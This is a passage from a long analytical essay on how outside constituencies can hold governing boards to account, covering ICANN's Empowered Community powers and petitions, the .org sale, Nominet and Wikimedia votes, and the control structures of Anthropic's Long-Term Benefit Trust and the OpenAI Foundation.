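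The seven directors nominated by the ASO, the ccNSO, the GNSO and the At-Large Community answer only to the body that nominated them. A petition to remove one of them goes to that body, which does not need support from another participant. After the forum there can be a week of public comment, and the body then has 21 days to decide by a three-quarters majority under its own internal procedures. The other participants have no vote, so a director nominated by the number registries could lose the confidence of users, governments and the whole domain industry and still remain on the board, as long as the registries were satisfied.

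The board can also remove one of its own members without cause if 12 of the 16 directors agree. The Community must consent, but the bylaws require it to do so "without deliberation", so its consent is a formality.

If an attempt to remove an individual director reaches a forum and then fails, no one can try again under the same procedure for the rest of that director's term. Terms normally last three years, so an early, poorly prepared attempt could protect the director for most of that time. The rule spares directors from repeated petitions, but it also gives their opponents a reason to wait until they are confident of winning.

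Recalling the whole board is harder. One participant must accept the petition, and at least two others must join it within seven days. The forum must include at least one face-to-face meeting, and under the bylaws every director is expected to attend. Four participants must then support the recall. If it succeeds, fifteen directors lose their seats at once and only the president stays.

To avoid leaving ICANN without a board, the Community must name interim directors when it announces the recall. It would need fifteen qualified people willing to join the board of an organization in crisis. The Community must designate permanent directors within 120 days, after the usual bodies have made their nominations. Until then, except in emergencies or where the law requires otherwise, the interim board must consult the leaders of ICANN's bodies before making major decisions. It must also hold a community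 forum before it materially changes ICANN's strategy, policies or management, which includes replacing the president.

### The limit on governments' vote

The board must try to reach agreement with governments over their consensus advice, which already gives governments an advantage. If governments could also vote on a challenge to a decision that followed their advice, they could help defeat the challenge, even without objecting. For example, rejecting a budget requires support from four of the five participants, so the budget would survive if governments and one other body stayed silent.

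A rule called the GAC carve-out, after the Governmental Advisory Committee, prevents this. It applies when the board adopts a resolution consistent with the governments' consensus advice and states in the resolution that the advice was a material factor. Governments can then join the Community's discussions of a challenge to that decision, but the Community does not count their support or objection.

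Suppose governments advise ICANN by consensus to pay for a new program, and the board includes it in the budget, citing their advice. If ALAC petitions against the budget because of that item, governments can defend the program at the forum but cannot vote. Rejecting the budget then requires support from three participants instead of four, and no more than one of the remaining participants may object. Without this adjustment, all four remaining participants would have to agree to reject it.

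Thresholds of three stay at three, so rejecting a standard bylaw change then requires three of four participants instead of three of five. This probably makes rejection little harder in practice, because governments would be unlikely to vote to reject their own advice.

The carve-out misses some cases of government influence. It applies only to advice that governments gave by consensus, and only if the board decides that the advice was a material factor in its decision. Governments would therefore keep their vote if the board did what they wanted but acted, or said it acted, mainly for other reasons.

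Governments keep their vote on recalling the whole board unless an independent panel has found that the board violated the bylaws or articles of incorporation in carrying out their advice. If the Community has already lost a dispute over such advice before a panel, that dispute cannot be the sole basis for a recall petition.

### Inspecting records and challenging the board

Any one Decisional Participant can ask to see ICANN's accounting records and the minutes of the board and its committees, and ICANN normally has 30 days to produce them. The accounting records must concern ICANN as a whole, and a participant cannot demand the underlying receipts or documents about one small part of the organization. ICANN may also refuse a request if it considers that a financial, commercial or political interest motivates it. This exception is broad because most participants represent people with such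 interests. By contrast, any director may inspect and copy any ICANN document at any reasonable time.

When three participants together demand an investigation of suspected fraud or gross mismanagement, ICANN itself hires the independent investigators. It must publish their report, but the board may remove confidential or legally privileged material first.

The Community's weakest form of challenge is a reconsideration request, which asks the board to look again at an action that affects the Community's powers. Two participants can bring the request to a forum, but three must then support it, with no more than one objecting. A board committee examines the request and makes a recommendation, and the full board makes the final decision, normally within 135 days of the committee receiving it.

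If the board ignores a valid Community decision, any participant that supported the decision can have the Community begin mediation with the board, without the other participants' support. If mediation fails, the same participant can propose a community independent review, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its own rules. The participant has 21 days to find a second supporter. If it finds one, a forum follows within 30 days or at the next public meeting, and the participants then have another 21 days to decide whether to proceed with the review.

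Since mediation has to come first, the Community cannot use this route against an ordinary board decision that it merely dislikes. But a single participant may be able to bring its own claim, because independent review is open to anyone harmed by an alleged breach of the bylaws. These reviews do not cover the allocation of internet numbers or disputes over who should run a country's domain.

### What the Community cannot do

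Neither the Community nor any of its participants can directly propose a change to the bylaws, even to a bylaw that defines their own powers. They have to persuade the board to begin the formal process, and if the board doesn't want the change, the Community cannot put it to a vote. ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook* (2025), a discussion draft, describes several ways for the community to suggest an amendment and work out its wording with ICANN's lawyers. These informal routes can succeed. Both sets of amendments the Community approved in July 2026 originated in reviews by community groups.

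The Empowered Community cannot make domain-name policy either. If the council of the GNSO, one of the Community's five members, approves a policy for generic domains by the required supermajority, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors decide that it would be against the interests of ICANN or its community. The five members acting together have no comparable way to put a policy before the board.

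The Community also cannot give orders to ICANN's staff. It has no employees, officers or property, and its official address is ICANN's office. If participants thought ICANN was neglecting security, for example, they could reject a budget and explain that ICANN should spend more on it. The board would have to consider the explanation, but the Community could not write the new budget or tell anyone to start the security work.

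## How outside powers are made legally enforceable

Any organization could copy the Empowered Community's list of powers into its own rules. The force of those powers would depend on whether someone outside the organization could sue the board for ignoring them, and whether the board could delete them on its own.

### Why ICANN has a designator and not a member

A California nonprofit can have members, but it doesn't need any. Membership here is a legal status, separate from joining a group or attending its meetings. As BTW Media explains, members have the right to vote on matters such as the choice of directors, a merger or the closing of the organization. State law also gives them other rights, including the right to inspect the accounts. In a nonprofit without members, the decisions they would have made generally go to the board. ICANN had no members, so its board had the final say.

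In February 2015 Robin Gross, a former chair of ICANN's noncommercial group, proposed a way to empower the community without creating members. *A Proposal for Creation of “Community Veto” Process*, published on CircleID, suggested amending the bylaws so that ICANN's bodies could together overturn certain board decisions and recall directors who performed badly. California law requires a nonprofit's board to keep ultimate control of its affairs, so the plan let the board reject a veto if enough directors voted to do so. Gross expected the threat of recall to make directors reluctant to do this, but a united board could still have made the final decision, which was the problem the community was trying to solve.

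The accountability working group's draft of August 2015 went much further and proposed making a community body ICANN's sole member. State law would then have given the body its main rights, and the board could not have repealed them. Commenters objected that state law gives a member too much power. A member cannot waive all of its statutory powers, which include dissolving the corporation, and commenters doubted that ICANN's bylaws could safely limit them. ICANN's board also opposed the model and suggested binding arbitration instead. The commenters had a point, because the model would have let the community dissolve ICANN when it had asked for a way to stop a bad budget.

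The working group settled on a sole designator. Under California nonprofit law, a designator can choose and remove directors but does not have a member's other rights. The bylaws give this status to the Empowered Community and state that the Community is not a member.

Designator status covers only board seats, so the Community's other powers need other protections. Suppose the Community validly rejects a budget and the board spends the money anyway. A Fundamental Bylaw protects the right to reject budgets, so the board cannot repeal that right during the dispute. After mediation and independent review, the Community can ask a court to enforce the review panel's ruling. As a last resort, it can use its designator rights to replace the directors who refused to comply, without having to prove anything about the budget to a judge.

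Under the compromise, the Decisional Participants lack the statutory right to inspect the accounts that a member would have had. They have only a right under the bylaws, with broad exceptions, and ICANN has refused an inspection request. BTW Media points out that a complaint about ICANN's culture, staffing or slowness may be very important but not fit any of the recognized actions.

### What a constituency director may and may not do

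Under ICANN's rules, directors do not represent the bodies that nominated them. This follows from California law, which requires every director of a nonprofit like ICANN to act in good faith for the corporation, with the care and inquiry of an ordinarily prudent person.

If ICANN's board considers raising domain name fees to rebuild its savings and individual users oppose the increase, the director whom the At-Large Community nominated may tell the board what users think, demand to see the figures and argue for a smaller increase. The director may vote against the increase if he or she concludes that it would damage ICANN. The director may also vote for it after seeing the figures, and users would have no legal complaint, because disagreeing with one's nominators is not a breach of duty. But the director may not vote against an increase that he or she believes ICANN needs just because users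 asked, or give them the board's confidential legal advice. Users therefore have influence mostly when they choose the director and when they decide whether to renominate or remove that person.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have a broader duty than directors of an ordinary corporation, so a director chosen by workers or users could give weight to those groups' interests even when doing so would not increase profits. The director would still have to consider the stockholders and the public benefit, and could not act as an advocate for one group.

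Workers and users cannot enforce that duty themselves. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only stockholders can sue over it, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the $83 offering price that Anthropic (2026) announced in November, $2 million would have bought about 24,000 shares. Courts also give wide latitude to directors who were well informed and had no conflict of interest.

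### Legal handles in a company

A company has shareholders, so outsiders who want formal authority over it need a legal mechanism that works alongside the shareholders' rights or overrides them. Six such mechanisms are available.

| Handle | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | The shareholders | Holders who sell, or a company that issues enough new shares to dilute them |
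| Special share class | Whoever holds the class | Usually its holder together with other shareholders |
| Trust | Its beneficiaries, or whoever the law or the trust agreement names | Whoever the trust agreement allows to amend or end it |
| Contract | The parties, and sometimes outsiders whom it names | The parties, by agreement |
| Attorney general's conditions | The attorney general | The attorney general and the organization, by agreement |
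| Statute | A regulator, or people to whom it gives a right to sue | The legislature |

Voting shares are the most familiar way to give outsiders enforceable power, but owning a large part of a company doesn't guarantee a vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, in shares that carry no vote on general matters. Conversely, a special share class can attach a large power to a single share with no financial value. The company's charter sets out that power, and the directors of a Delaware company cannot amend its charter alone. If an amendment would harm the rights of a particular class, the holders of that class normally vote on it separately.

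An individual who holds the special share may die, change their mind or need money. A trust deals with this by giving the share to trustees, who must use it for the purpose stated in the trust agreement. If the trust has a purpose but no named beneficiaries, the agreement needs to say who may sue trustees who neglect that purpose. Trust agreements are often private, so the public may be unable to find out who can sue.

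Contracts can give outsiders considerable power even if they own no shares. Anthropic's suppliers, for instance, have rights over when the company can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. The best-known attempt to protect a social mission by contract is the agreement under which Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. It created an independent board, made up mostly of people from the Ben & Jerry's side. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) calls this arrangement unique. These directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

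In 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's announced that the brand would not renew the license of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, its parent company, Unilever, then lost billions of dollars in market value amid boycotts, lawsuits and sales of its stock by state pension funds. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream. It later spun off its whole ice cream business.

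*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, concludes that a company with a social purpose is highly vulnerable when its only shareholder has different aims. Only stockholders can enforce a benefit corporation's duties, so if a parent company owns all the stock, no one else can enforce them. The independent directors had a contract, but Unilever controlled the assets and could act before a court decided what the contract meant. A power to stop something irreversible, such as the sale of permanent rights, needs a remedy that works before it happens.

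State attorneys general in the United States supervise charities, so when a charity wants to reorganize a business it controls, they can demand commitments in return for not opposing the plan. The attorney general can then enforce those commitments in court. Members of the public can complain to the attorney general, but they usually cannot force a lawsuit.

A statute is the only one of the six mechanisms that does not need the company's consent, and the company cannot negotiate its way out later. It can also create the other mechanisms, for example by requiring companies to give shares to the public or board seats to workers. But legislatures act slowly, can change their minds, and have power only within their own territory. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests that AI companies start by publishing who inside them can stop a decision, then give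 an outsider that power by contract, and that governments later make it law. For now the paper asks only for publication, which it acknowledges would not by itself let outsiders stop anything.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic combines a special share class with a trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the company's outside lawyers, describes a plan to give a group of experts the power, over time, to elect a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the five trustees should have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of stockholders.

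Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added a second controlling group alongside the trust. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
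| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them even if every other shareholder objects. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

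Anthropic's trustees choose four of its seven directors, but they cannot use that majority to give the company orders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a new model too dangerous to release, they could advise the company to wait. If the company went ahead, they could replace their four directors with people more likely to object, but the new directors would owe Anthropic the same duties and would have to decide for themselves. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), found no explicit requirement that such a release decision go to the board.

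The majority is also fragile. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. In early October 2026, the trust had filled only three of its seats, so its directors equaled the other three in number. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force generally let the chief executive break a tie. A single resignation had therefore deprived the trust's directors of their majority until the trustees found a replacement.

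The rules on who could abolish the trust's power have also changed. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, since trustees who knew investors could dismiss them would not push too far. The charter did not contain the switch. In examining the arrangement, loops found that converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the consent of the trust and large majorities of other stockholders. loops inferred that the means of ending the trust must be in its agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

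Public investors no longer have enough votes to outweigh the founders. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would do this through their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in September as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The trust may therefore protect Anthropic's mission well against impatient investors, but it offers less protection if the founders and employees want to take a risk.

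According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report on the filing, directors would keep their public benefit duties even if the trust lost its share. But enforcing those duties would then depend on stockholder lawsuits, and nobody with an explicit mandate to protect the public would choose any director.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the California memorandum

OpenAI's formal arrangement looks stronger. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. That power is part of a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general, who can therefore object if OpenAI tries to take it away.

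The memorandum also gives the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no power this direct. Normally, an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting for him decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can then intervene, but as with ICANN's rejection actions, the release goes ahead if it does nothing.

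The Foundation seems unlikely to use its powers against the company, because the two boards overlap. Fried told Gioino that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. If they dismissed that board, they would mostly be dismissing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she said directors who serve on both boards would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

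OpenAI has kept some Foundation directors off the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. This separation is a safeguard for the committee, which can halt a release without first persuading the company's directors. It does less for the Foundation's power to replace those directors, because that still requires a majority of the Foundation's board, and most of its members also sit on the company's board.

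California's attorney general can enforce the memorandum, but ChatGPT users and OpenAI's employees have no such role under it. OpenAI and the attorney general could also agree to change the memorandum. Fried would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for this if its structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. An attorney general could refuse, but would have to weigh a large local employer's warnings about its future.

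A legally valid power can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its authority to dismiss Altman. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors soon left, although no court had ruled against them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company should say whether anyone has used a power to stop a decision, or tested it with independent observers present, because a power that has been neither used nor tested in this way is only a claim.

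### Who chooses the trustees

Both companies rely on trustees, and neither the public nor any other outside constituency chooses them. At Anthropic, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

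The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The four in office at the time of the listing were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They have relevant experience and apparently no financial stake, but no group of users, workers or citizens can remove them if they do badly.

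At OpenAI, the Foundation's board fills its own vacancies. Fried says that Altman selected the current directors. If so, the chief executive chose the people who can replace his board. The memorandum lets California hold OpenAI to its promises, but the Foundation's directors still control the Foundation. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the guardians at both companies as "self-appointed" and focuses mainly on the risk to investors, whom the guardians can override. People outside the companies cannot override or replace the guardians either.

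Company law would allow a trust agreement to let outside constituencies elect trustees and remove them. A workers' body could elect one trustee, consumer groups another and a citizens' assembly a third. The trustees would still use the trust's single share to elect directors, and those directors would still owe their duties to the company.

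## What happened when outside constituencies used their powers

In its first ten years, the Empowered Community approved changes to Fundamental Bylaws but never canceled a board decision or removed a director. Two petitions got as far as the stage where other Decisional Participants are asked for support. Both came from ALAC, the committee for individual internet users, and no other participant supported either one.

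### The Empowered Community's record

| Use of the powers | Count, October 2016 to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Changes to Fundamental Bylaws approved | At least four sets |
| Petitions that one participant asked the others to support | 2 |
| Petitions that found a second supporter | 0 |
| Board decisions rejected | 0 |
| Directors removed | 0 |

The approvals concerned changes that hardly anyone opposed.

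| Approval | Subject | Participants in favor |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A new board committee to handle requests for reconsideration | All five |
| November 2023 | The articles on reviewing the IANA naming work and separating it from ICANN | All five |
| January 2025 | How reconsideration and independent review apply to ICANN's grant program | All but the ASO |
| July 2026 | The timing of naming reviews and the committee that monitors the naming service | All but the GAC |

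The Empowered Community's first approval of a change to ICANN's fundamental bylaws was mainly a test of the procedure. According to Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* (2017), the GNSO was still working out how to choose its representative. ALAC's chair wanted more detail about the committee the change would create, and someone asked whether creating it was urgent. All five participants then approved the change, which Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*, a trade news article, called largely symbolic.

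The later notices from the Empowered Community Administration list only the bodies that approved, so it is unclear whether the missing one objected or didn't answer. In both cases, the other four approvals were more than enough.

Most opportunities to reject a decision passed without a petition. The Empowered Community Administration certified that nobody had petitioned against ICANN's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. It certified the same for the IANA budgets for the financial years 2025, 2026 and 2027, and for changes to the standard bylaws in October 2023 that dealt partly with the Nominating Committee's membership and terms.

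### The 2025 petition

ICANN's bylaws require a team drawn from the community to review its accountability and transparency at least every five years. The third team first met in April 2019, so the fourth review should have begun by April 2024. According to a motion before the GNSO Council (2025), ICANN asked its constituent bodies about a delay, and three of the five that replied supported it. They pointed out that ICANN had not yet carried out all the recommendations of the third review, and that volunteers were struggling with several review projects at once. The other two, both advisory committees, wanted the review to start on time. The board postponed the review for up to twelve months. In May 2025 it extended the delay without setting an end date, and told ICANN's chief executive to start designing a new program of reviews.

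ALAC responded on 19 June with a petition for a community reconsideration request, which would have asked the board to look at its decision again. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, reported that no participant had tried this since ICANN split from the US government. In the petition, ALAC accused the board of breaking the bylaws and "usurping" the community. It challenged the delay, the order to design a new program and the plan for a community dialogue about reviews, according to a notice to the number registries' communities (ASO, 2025). The other four participants had 21 days to respond.

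The petition surprised several members of the GNSO's council. At an ICANN meeting in Prague earlier that month, leaders of the various bodies had discussed having the board amend the bylaws instead, to suspend all the reviews while the community examined the whole system, which became known as the "review of reviews". If the community missed a deadline, the old obligations would return. Paul McGrady, a council member, thought everyone had agreed to this and asked colleagues whether they felt "blindsided". Anne Aikman-Scalese, a non-voting member, defended ALAC, arguing that it had faced a deadline to protect the community's position when nobody had put an actual proposal to the board.

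They also disagreed about what the overdue review could achieve. ALAC wanted the fourth review team to examine the review system itself. Tomslin Samme-Nlar, of the noncommercial users' group, replied that the bylaws did not allow anyone to limit the team's scope in advance, so it might spend its time on other subjects and produce another long list of recommendations.

The trademark owners' group was the only part of the GNSO to back the petition. In *Petition for an EC Request Reconsideration on the postponement of ATRT4*, Payne (2025) gave the group's view that ICANN "cannot ignore its bylaws for the sake of convenience". The group accepted that the reviews were badly backlogged and flawed. It wanted the petition to remain pending while the community negotiated a remedy, in case the negotiations dragged on. But the GNSO could join the petition only with a simple majority in each of its council's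 two houses. The noncommercial group preferred the bylaw amendment, and the companies that sell domains thought a petition premature while talks continued. The companies that run generic domains also pointed to the Prague plan.

The GNSO Council met on 10 July, about 18 hours before the deadline, and declined to join, according to Chew's report to ALAC, *Summary Report for GNSO Council 10 July 2025 meeting* (2025). It postponed a vote on a motion to express appreciation for ALAC's concerns and endorse the Prague plan.

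The ccNSO had refused to support ALAC's request the day before. Reynoso's (2025) letter to ALAC's chair, *Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request*, described a "vicious cycle" in which ICANN often began a new review late and before it had dealt with the results of the last one. The country-code operators wanted to fix the system before starting another review. Reynoso also thanked ALAC for using its right to petition.

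The number registries and governments did not support the petition either. Murphy had expected governments to be ALAC's most natural ally. When ALAC's liaison to governments reported in July, a colleague was surprised that the report did not mention any response from them. The liaison replied on an ICANN mailing list that the omission was intentional and offered to explain on a call.

The Empowered Community Administration's *Community Reconsideration Termination Notice* (2025) certified that the petition expired at the end of 10 July, Los Angeles time. In a letter to ICANN's leaders the following month, ALAC (2025) accepted the outcome but said it was deeply concerned about the precedent. A year later it was more critical, claiming that the other participants had dismissed its petition "without explanation". That was unfair to the ccNSO, which had sent its reasons even though the rules did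 not require any, and to the GNSO, which had debated the matter at length.

### The 2026 petition

The amendment the board approved in May 2026 largely followed the Prague plan. It paused the reviews for 12 months and allowed one extension, for a maximum total pause of 24 months. If no new system had replaced the reviews by then, they would restart in sequence, beginning with the accountability review within 90 days.

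ALAC's first reaction was fairly mild. A draft comment on At-Large's *Standard Bylaws Amendment* page accepted the 90-day restart and asked that the pause remain exceptional. ALAC's petition focused on the worst case, in which a 24-month pause, 90 days to restart and about a year of work would delay the next accountability report until September 2029, more than nine years after the last one in May 2020. ALAC also complained that the board was rewriting an obligation it had already failed to meet. ICANN had still not properly carried out recommendations from a review of competition and consumer trust that ended in 2018. ALAC thought ICANN was paying too much attention to a lucrative new round of top-level domains.

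ALAC delivered the petition on 1 June, the last possible day, which left the other participants one week to respond. The GNSO's council held an extraordinary meeting on Sunday 7 June and cast 20 votes against joining and none in favor. The minutes of the GNSO Council (2026) show some sympathy for ALAC despite the vote. The noncommercial group agreed with some of ALAC's points. Internet providers said they had shared its worries about delay in the past, but feared that a challenge would undermine the half-finished review of reviews. The companies that sell domains lacked time to agree on an official position. Susan Payne, by then the council's chair, suggested discussing the timetable at the next ICANN meeting.

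The trademark owners had changed sides, for reasons given in an email that Chew forwarded to ALAC (*GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*, 2026). Most of the members who expressed a view still supported ALAC's concerns in principle. But the amendment replaced an open-ended breach of the bylaws with a time limit, as the group had asked a year earlier. The group also thought that rejecting the amendment might delay the reviews even longer.

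That was a strong objection. The old rule had required a review by April 2024, and ICANN had ignored it for two years. If the Community had restored the rule by rejecting the amendment, ICANN could have kept ignoring it unless somebody took the matter to independent review.

The ccNSO's council also met on 7 June and refused, according to a message on an ICANN mailing list. *Feedback on ALAC's Rejection action petition* (Boswinkel, 2026) contains the comments it considered. Jordan Carter, a council member, sympathized with ALAC's argument in principle but pointed out that the ccNSO itself had instigated the delay. Roelof Meijer, of the Dutch registry SIDN, wrote that breaking the bylaws exposed ICANN to legal risk and that the amendment fixed this. He added that if anyone misused the amendment later, the Empowered Community had "ample measures to rectify that".

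Meijer's confidence is hard to reconcile with the Community's record. The Community cannot repeal an amendment once it takes effect, and nearly every way of challenging a later misuse requires support from more than one participant. ALAC had already failed twice to get another participant's support.

The regional number registries asked their communities by email whether to support the petition. Nobody wrote in favor, so the Number Resource Organization announced that the Address Supporting Organization would not join. The governments' committee also did not offer support before the deadline, and the Empowered Community Administration ended the process on 9 June.

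Both petitions failed for the same formal reason, and lack of time only partly explains why. In 2025 the other participants had three weeks, and those that gave reasons mostly objected to the substance. In 2026 they had one week, which was too short for at least one group to settle its position, but the trademark owners and the country-code operators considered the argument and rejected it. The other bodies also treated a request for a public discussion as a request to oppose the board. A second supporter in 2026 would have secured only a forum, where ALAC might have won a firmer date for the next review. Several groups agreed with some of ALAC's concerns, but none thought a forum was worth voting for.

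### The sale of .org

The largest dispute of the Community's first ten years, over the sale of the .org registry, did not involve a petition. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell Public Interest Registry, which runs the .org domain, to the investment firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. Many charities and other nonprofits use .org addresses, and they feared that a profit-seeking owner would raise prices or give in to pressure to take down websites.

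ICANN had a say in the sale of Public Interest Registry because the registry's contract to run .org required ICANN's consent to a change of control. The Empowered Community had no equivalent power. Domain Incite reviewed the Community's nine powers and found only four that might apply: removing individual directors, recalling the board, challenging a decision through reconsideration or independent review, and going to court. These would have put pressure on the board or challenged its conduct, but none would have let the Community vote on the sale.

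On 31 December 2019 the ASO used its right to inspect ICANN's records. It asked for any documents about how ICANN would consider the sale and consult the people affected, so that it could decide whether it might need to use the Community's powers. The ASO normally takes no part in domain name disputes, which may have made its request harder to refuse as commercially or politically motivated.

ICANN still refused, on narrower grounds. John Jeffrey, its general counsel, replied that the right covered only financial records and board minutes, and that these contained nothing about the sale. He invited the ASO to submit a narrower request. Domain Incite observed that anyone could ask for more under ICANN's ordinary disclosure policy than the ASO, one of its official overseers, could under the bylaws.

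Jeffrey's reading fits the text of the bylaw, but it made the right almost useless for the ASO's purpose. A participant that wants to stop a decision needs information while staff are still preparing that decision, and the minutes may contain nothing about it at that stage.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervises the state's nonprofits, had stronger powers. In January 2020 he asked ICANN for documents about the sale, and in a letter on 15 April he urged it to refuse consent. He criticized the debt that the deal would place on the registry and the lack of information about Ethos Capital, and warned that his office would take whatever action it needed to protect the public. On 30 April ICANN's board refused consent. It objected to replacing a nonprofit owner with one that answered to investors, and to $360 million of new debt.

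ICANN's board therefore formally decided the outcome by using its contractual right to withhold consent. The attorney general's letter probably had considerable influence, because it arrived just before the board was due to decide and came from an official who could take ICANN to court, but it was not necessarily decisive. Nonprofits, internet users and members of the US Congress had been protesting for months, and the board had its own concerns about the debt. The Empowered Community might have contributed if directors worried about a recall or an independent review, but no participant formally proposed either, and the only participant that used a power got no documents.

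### Nominet and Wikimedia

Two votes elsewhere had clearer results. Nominet, the company that runs the .uk domain, belongs to its members, mostly businesses that sell domain names. By early 2021 many of them objected to higher prices, generous executive pay, smaller charitable donations and expensive ventures outside the domain business. Simon Blackler, who ran a hosting company, organized a campaign to remove five directors, including the chair and the chief executive.

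Under British company law, members with 5% of the votes can demand a general meeting, and a simple majority of the votes cast there can remove a director. At Nominet, members with more domains have more votes, up to a limit. During the campaign the board offered concessions, including a price freeze. The chief executive resigned the day before the meeting, and on 22 March the members passed the resolution by 52.74% to 47.26%. Members cast just over half of the possible votes, so those with about 28% of the total changed the leadership.

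In 2024, a charter for the movement around the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, went to a vote. Volunteers had spent several years drafting it. It would have created a Global Council with a role in decisions such as how to distribute grants. The charter needed approval from individual contributors, affiliates (national chapters and similar groups) and the Foundation's board.

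| Voters on the Wikimedia charter | For | Against | Neutral | Support, leaving out neutral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,710 | 623 | 113 | 73.3% |
| Affiliates | 93 | 18 | 18 | 83.8% |

The board voted against the charter on 8 July, one day before voting closed for everyone else, so its decision could not have depended on the final count. The board considered the proposed council costly and its purpose unclear, and offered to test parts of the plan in smaller pilot projects. Contributors help choose some of the trustees, but those trustees, like ICANN's directors, are free to vote against the wishes of the people who chose them.

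Wikimedia's contributors lost even though their proposal had far more support than Blackler's at Nominet, because they needed the consent of the board whose authority they wanted to share. The law already gave Nominet's members the power to dismiss directors, so they needed only a majority of the votes cast.

Nominet's members were also easier to organize. They knew the company, paid its fees and could see what its decisions cost them. Most people who use .uk websites had no vote, so the result shows more about what an industry can do to the company that serves it than about what the public can do. ALAC speaks for a much wider group, but it could not force a vote as Blackler did.

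### Does an unused power deter, or is it out of reach?

The Community has no rejections on record, which could be a sign of success. If directors know that the Community can reject a budget, they may drop an unpopular item before the vote, so nobody has a reason to petition. It could also mean that the powers are too difficult to use and that directors know they can safely ignore them. Or most participants may simply have been content with what the board was doing.

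The two petitions fit the third explanation best. Most of ALAC's potential partners preferred a delay, so we can infer little from their refusal about what they would do if they strongly opposed a decision. The petitions show that one determined participant did little to deter the board. In 2026 the board knew about ALAC's serious concerns from its public comments and approved the amendment anyway. But the board was following a plan that the GNSO had discussed and the ccNSO broadly favored. Directors may have chosen that plan to avoid a fight with several bodies at once, or because they agreed with it.

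Nominet's board began making concessions once members had organized a credible campaign, which gives some idea of how deterrence works. ICANN's board did not withdraw its decision after either of ALAC's petitions, but both expired so quickly that the board was never under much pressure.

To separate the explanations, a researcher could look for decisions that at least three participants opposed in public comments before the board voted. If the powers deter the board, it should usually have backed down on these decisions, and more often than on equally unpopular ones that the Community cannot reject, such as contracts with domain operators. Without that comparison, the researcher could not tell whether the board feared rejection or was persuaded by the comments. Internal papers would help too, especially if they showed that staff had advised directors to change a plan because it might not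 survive a petition.

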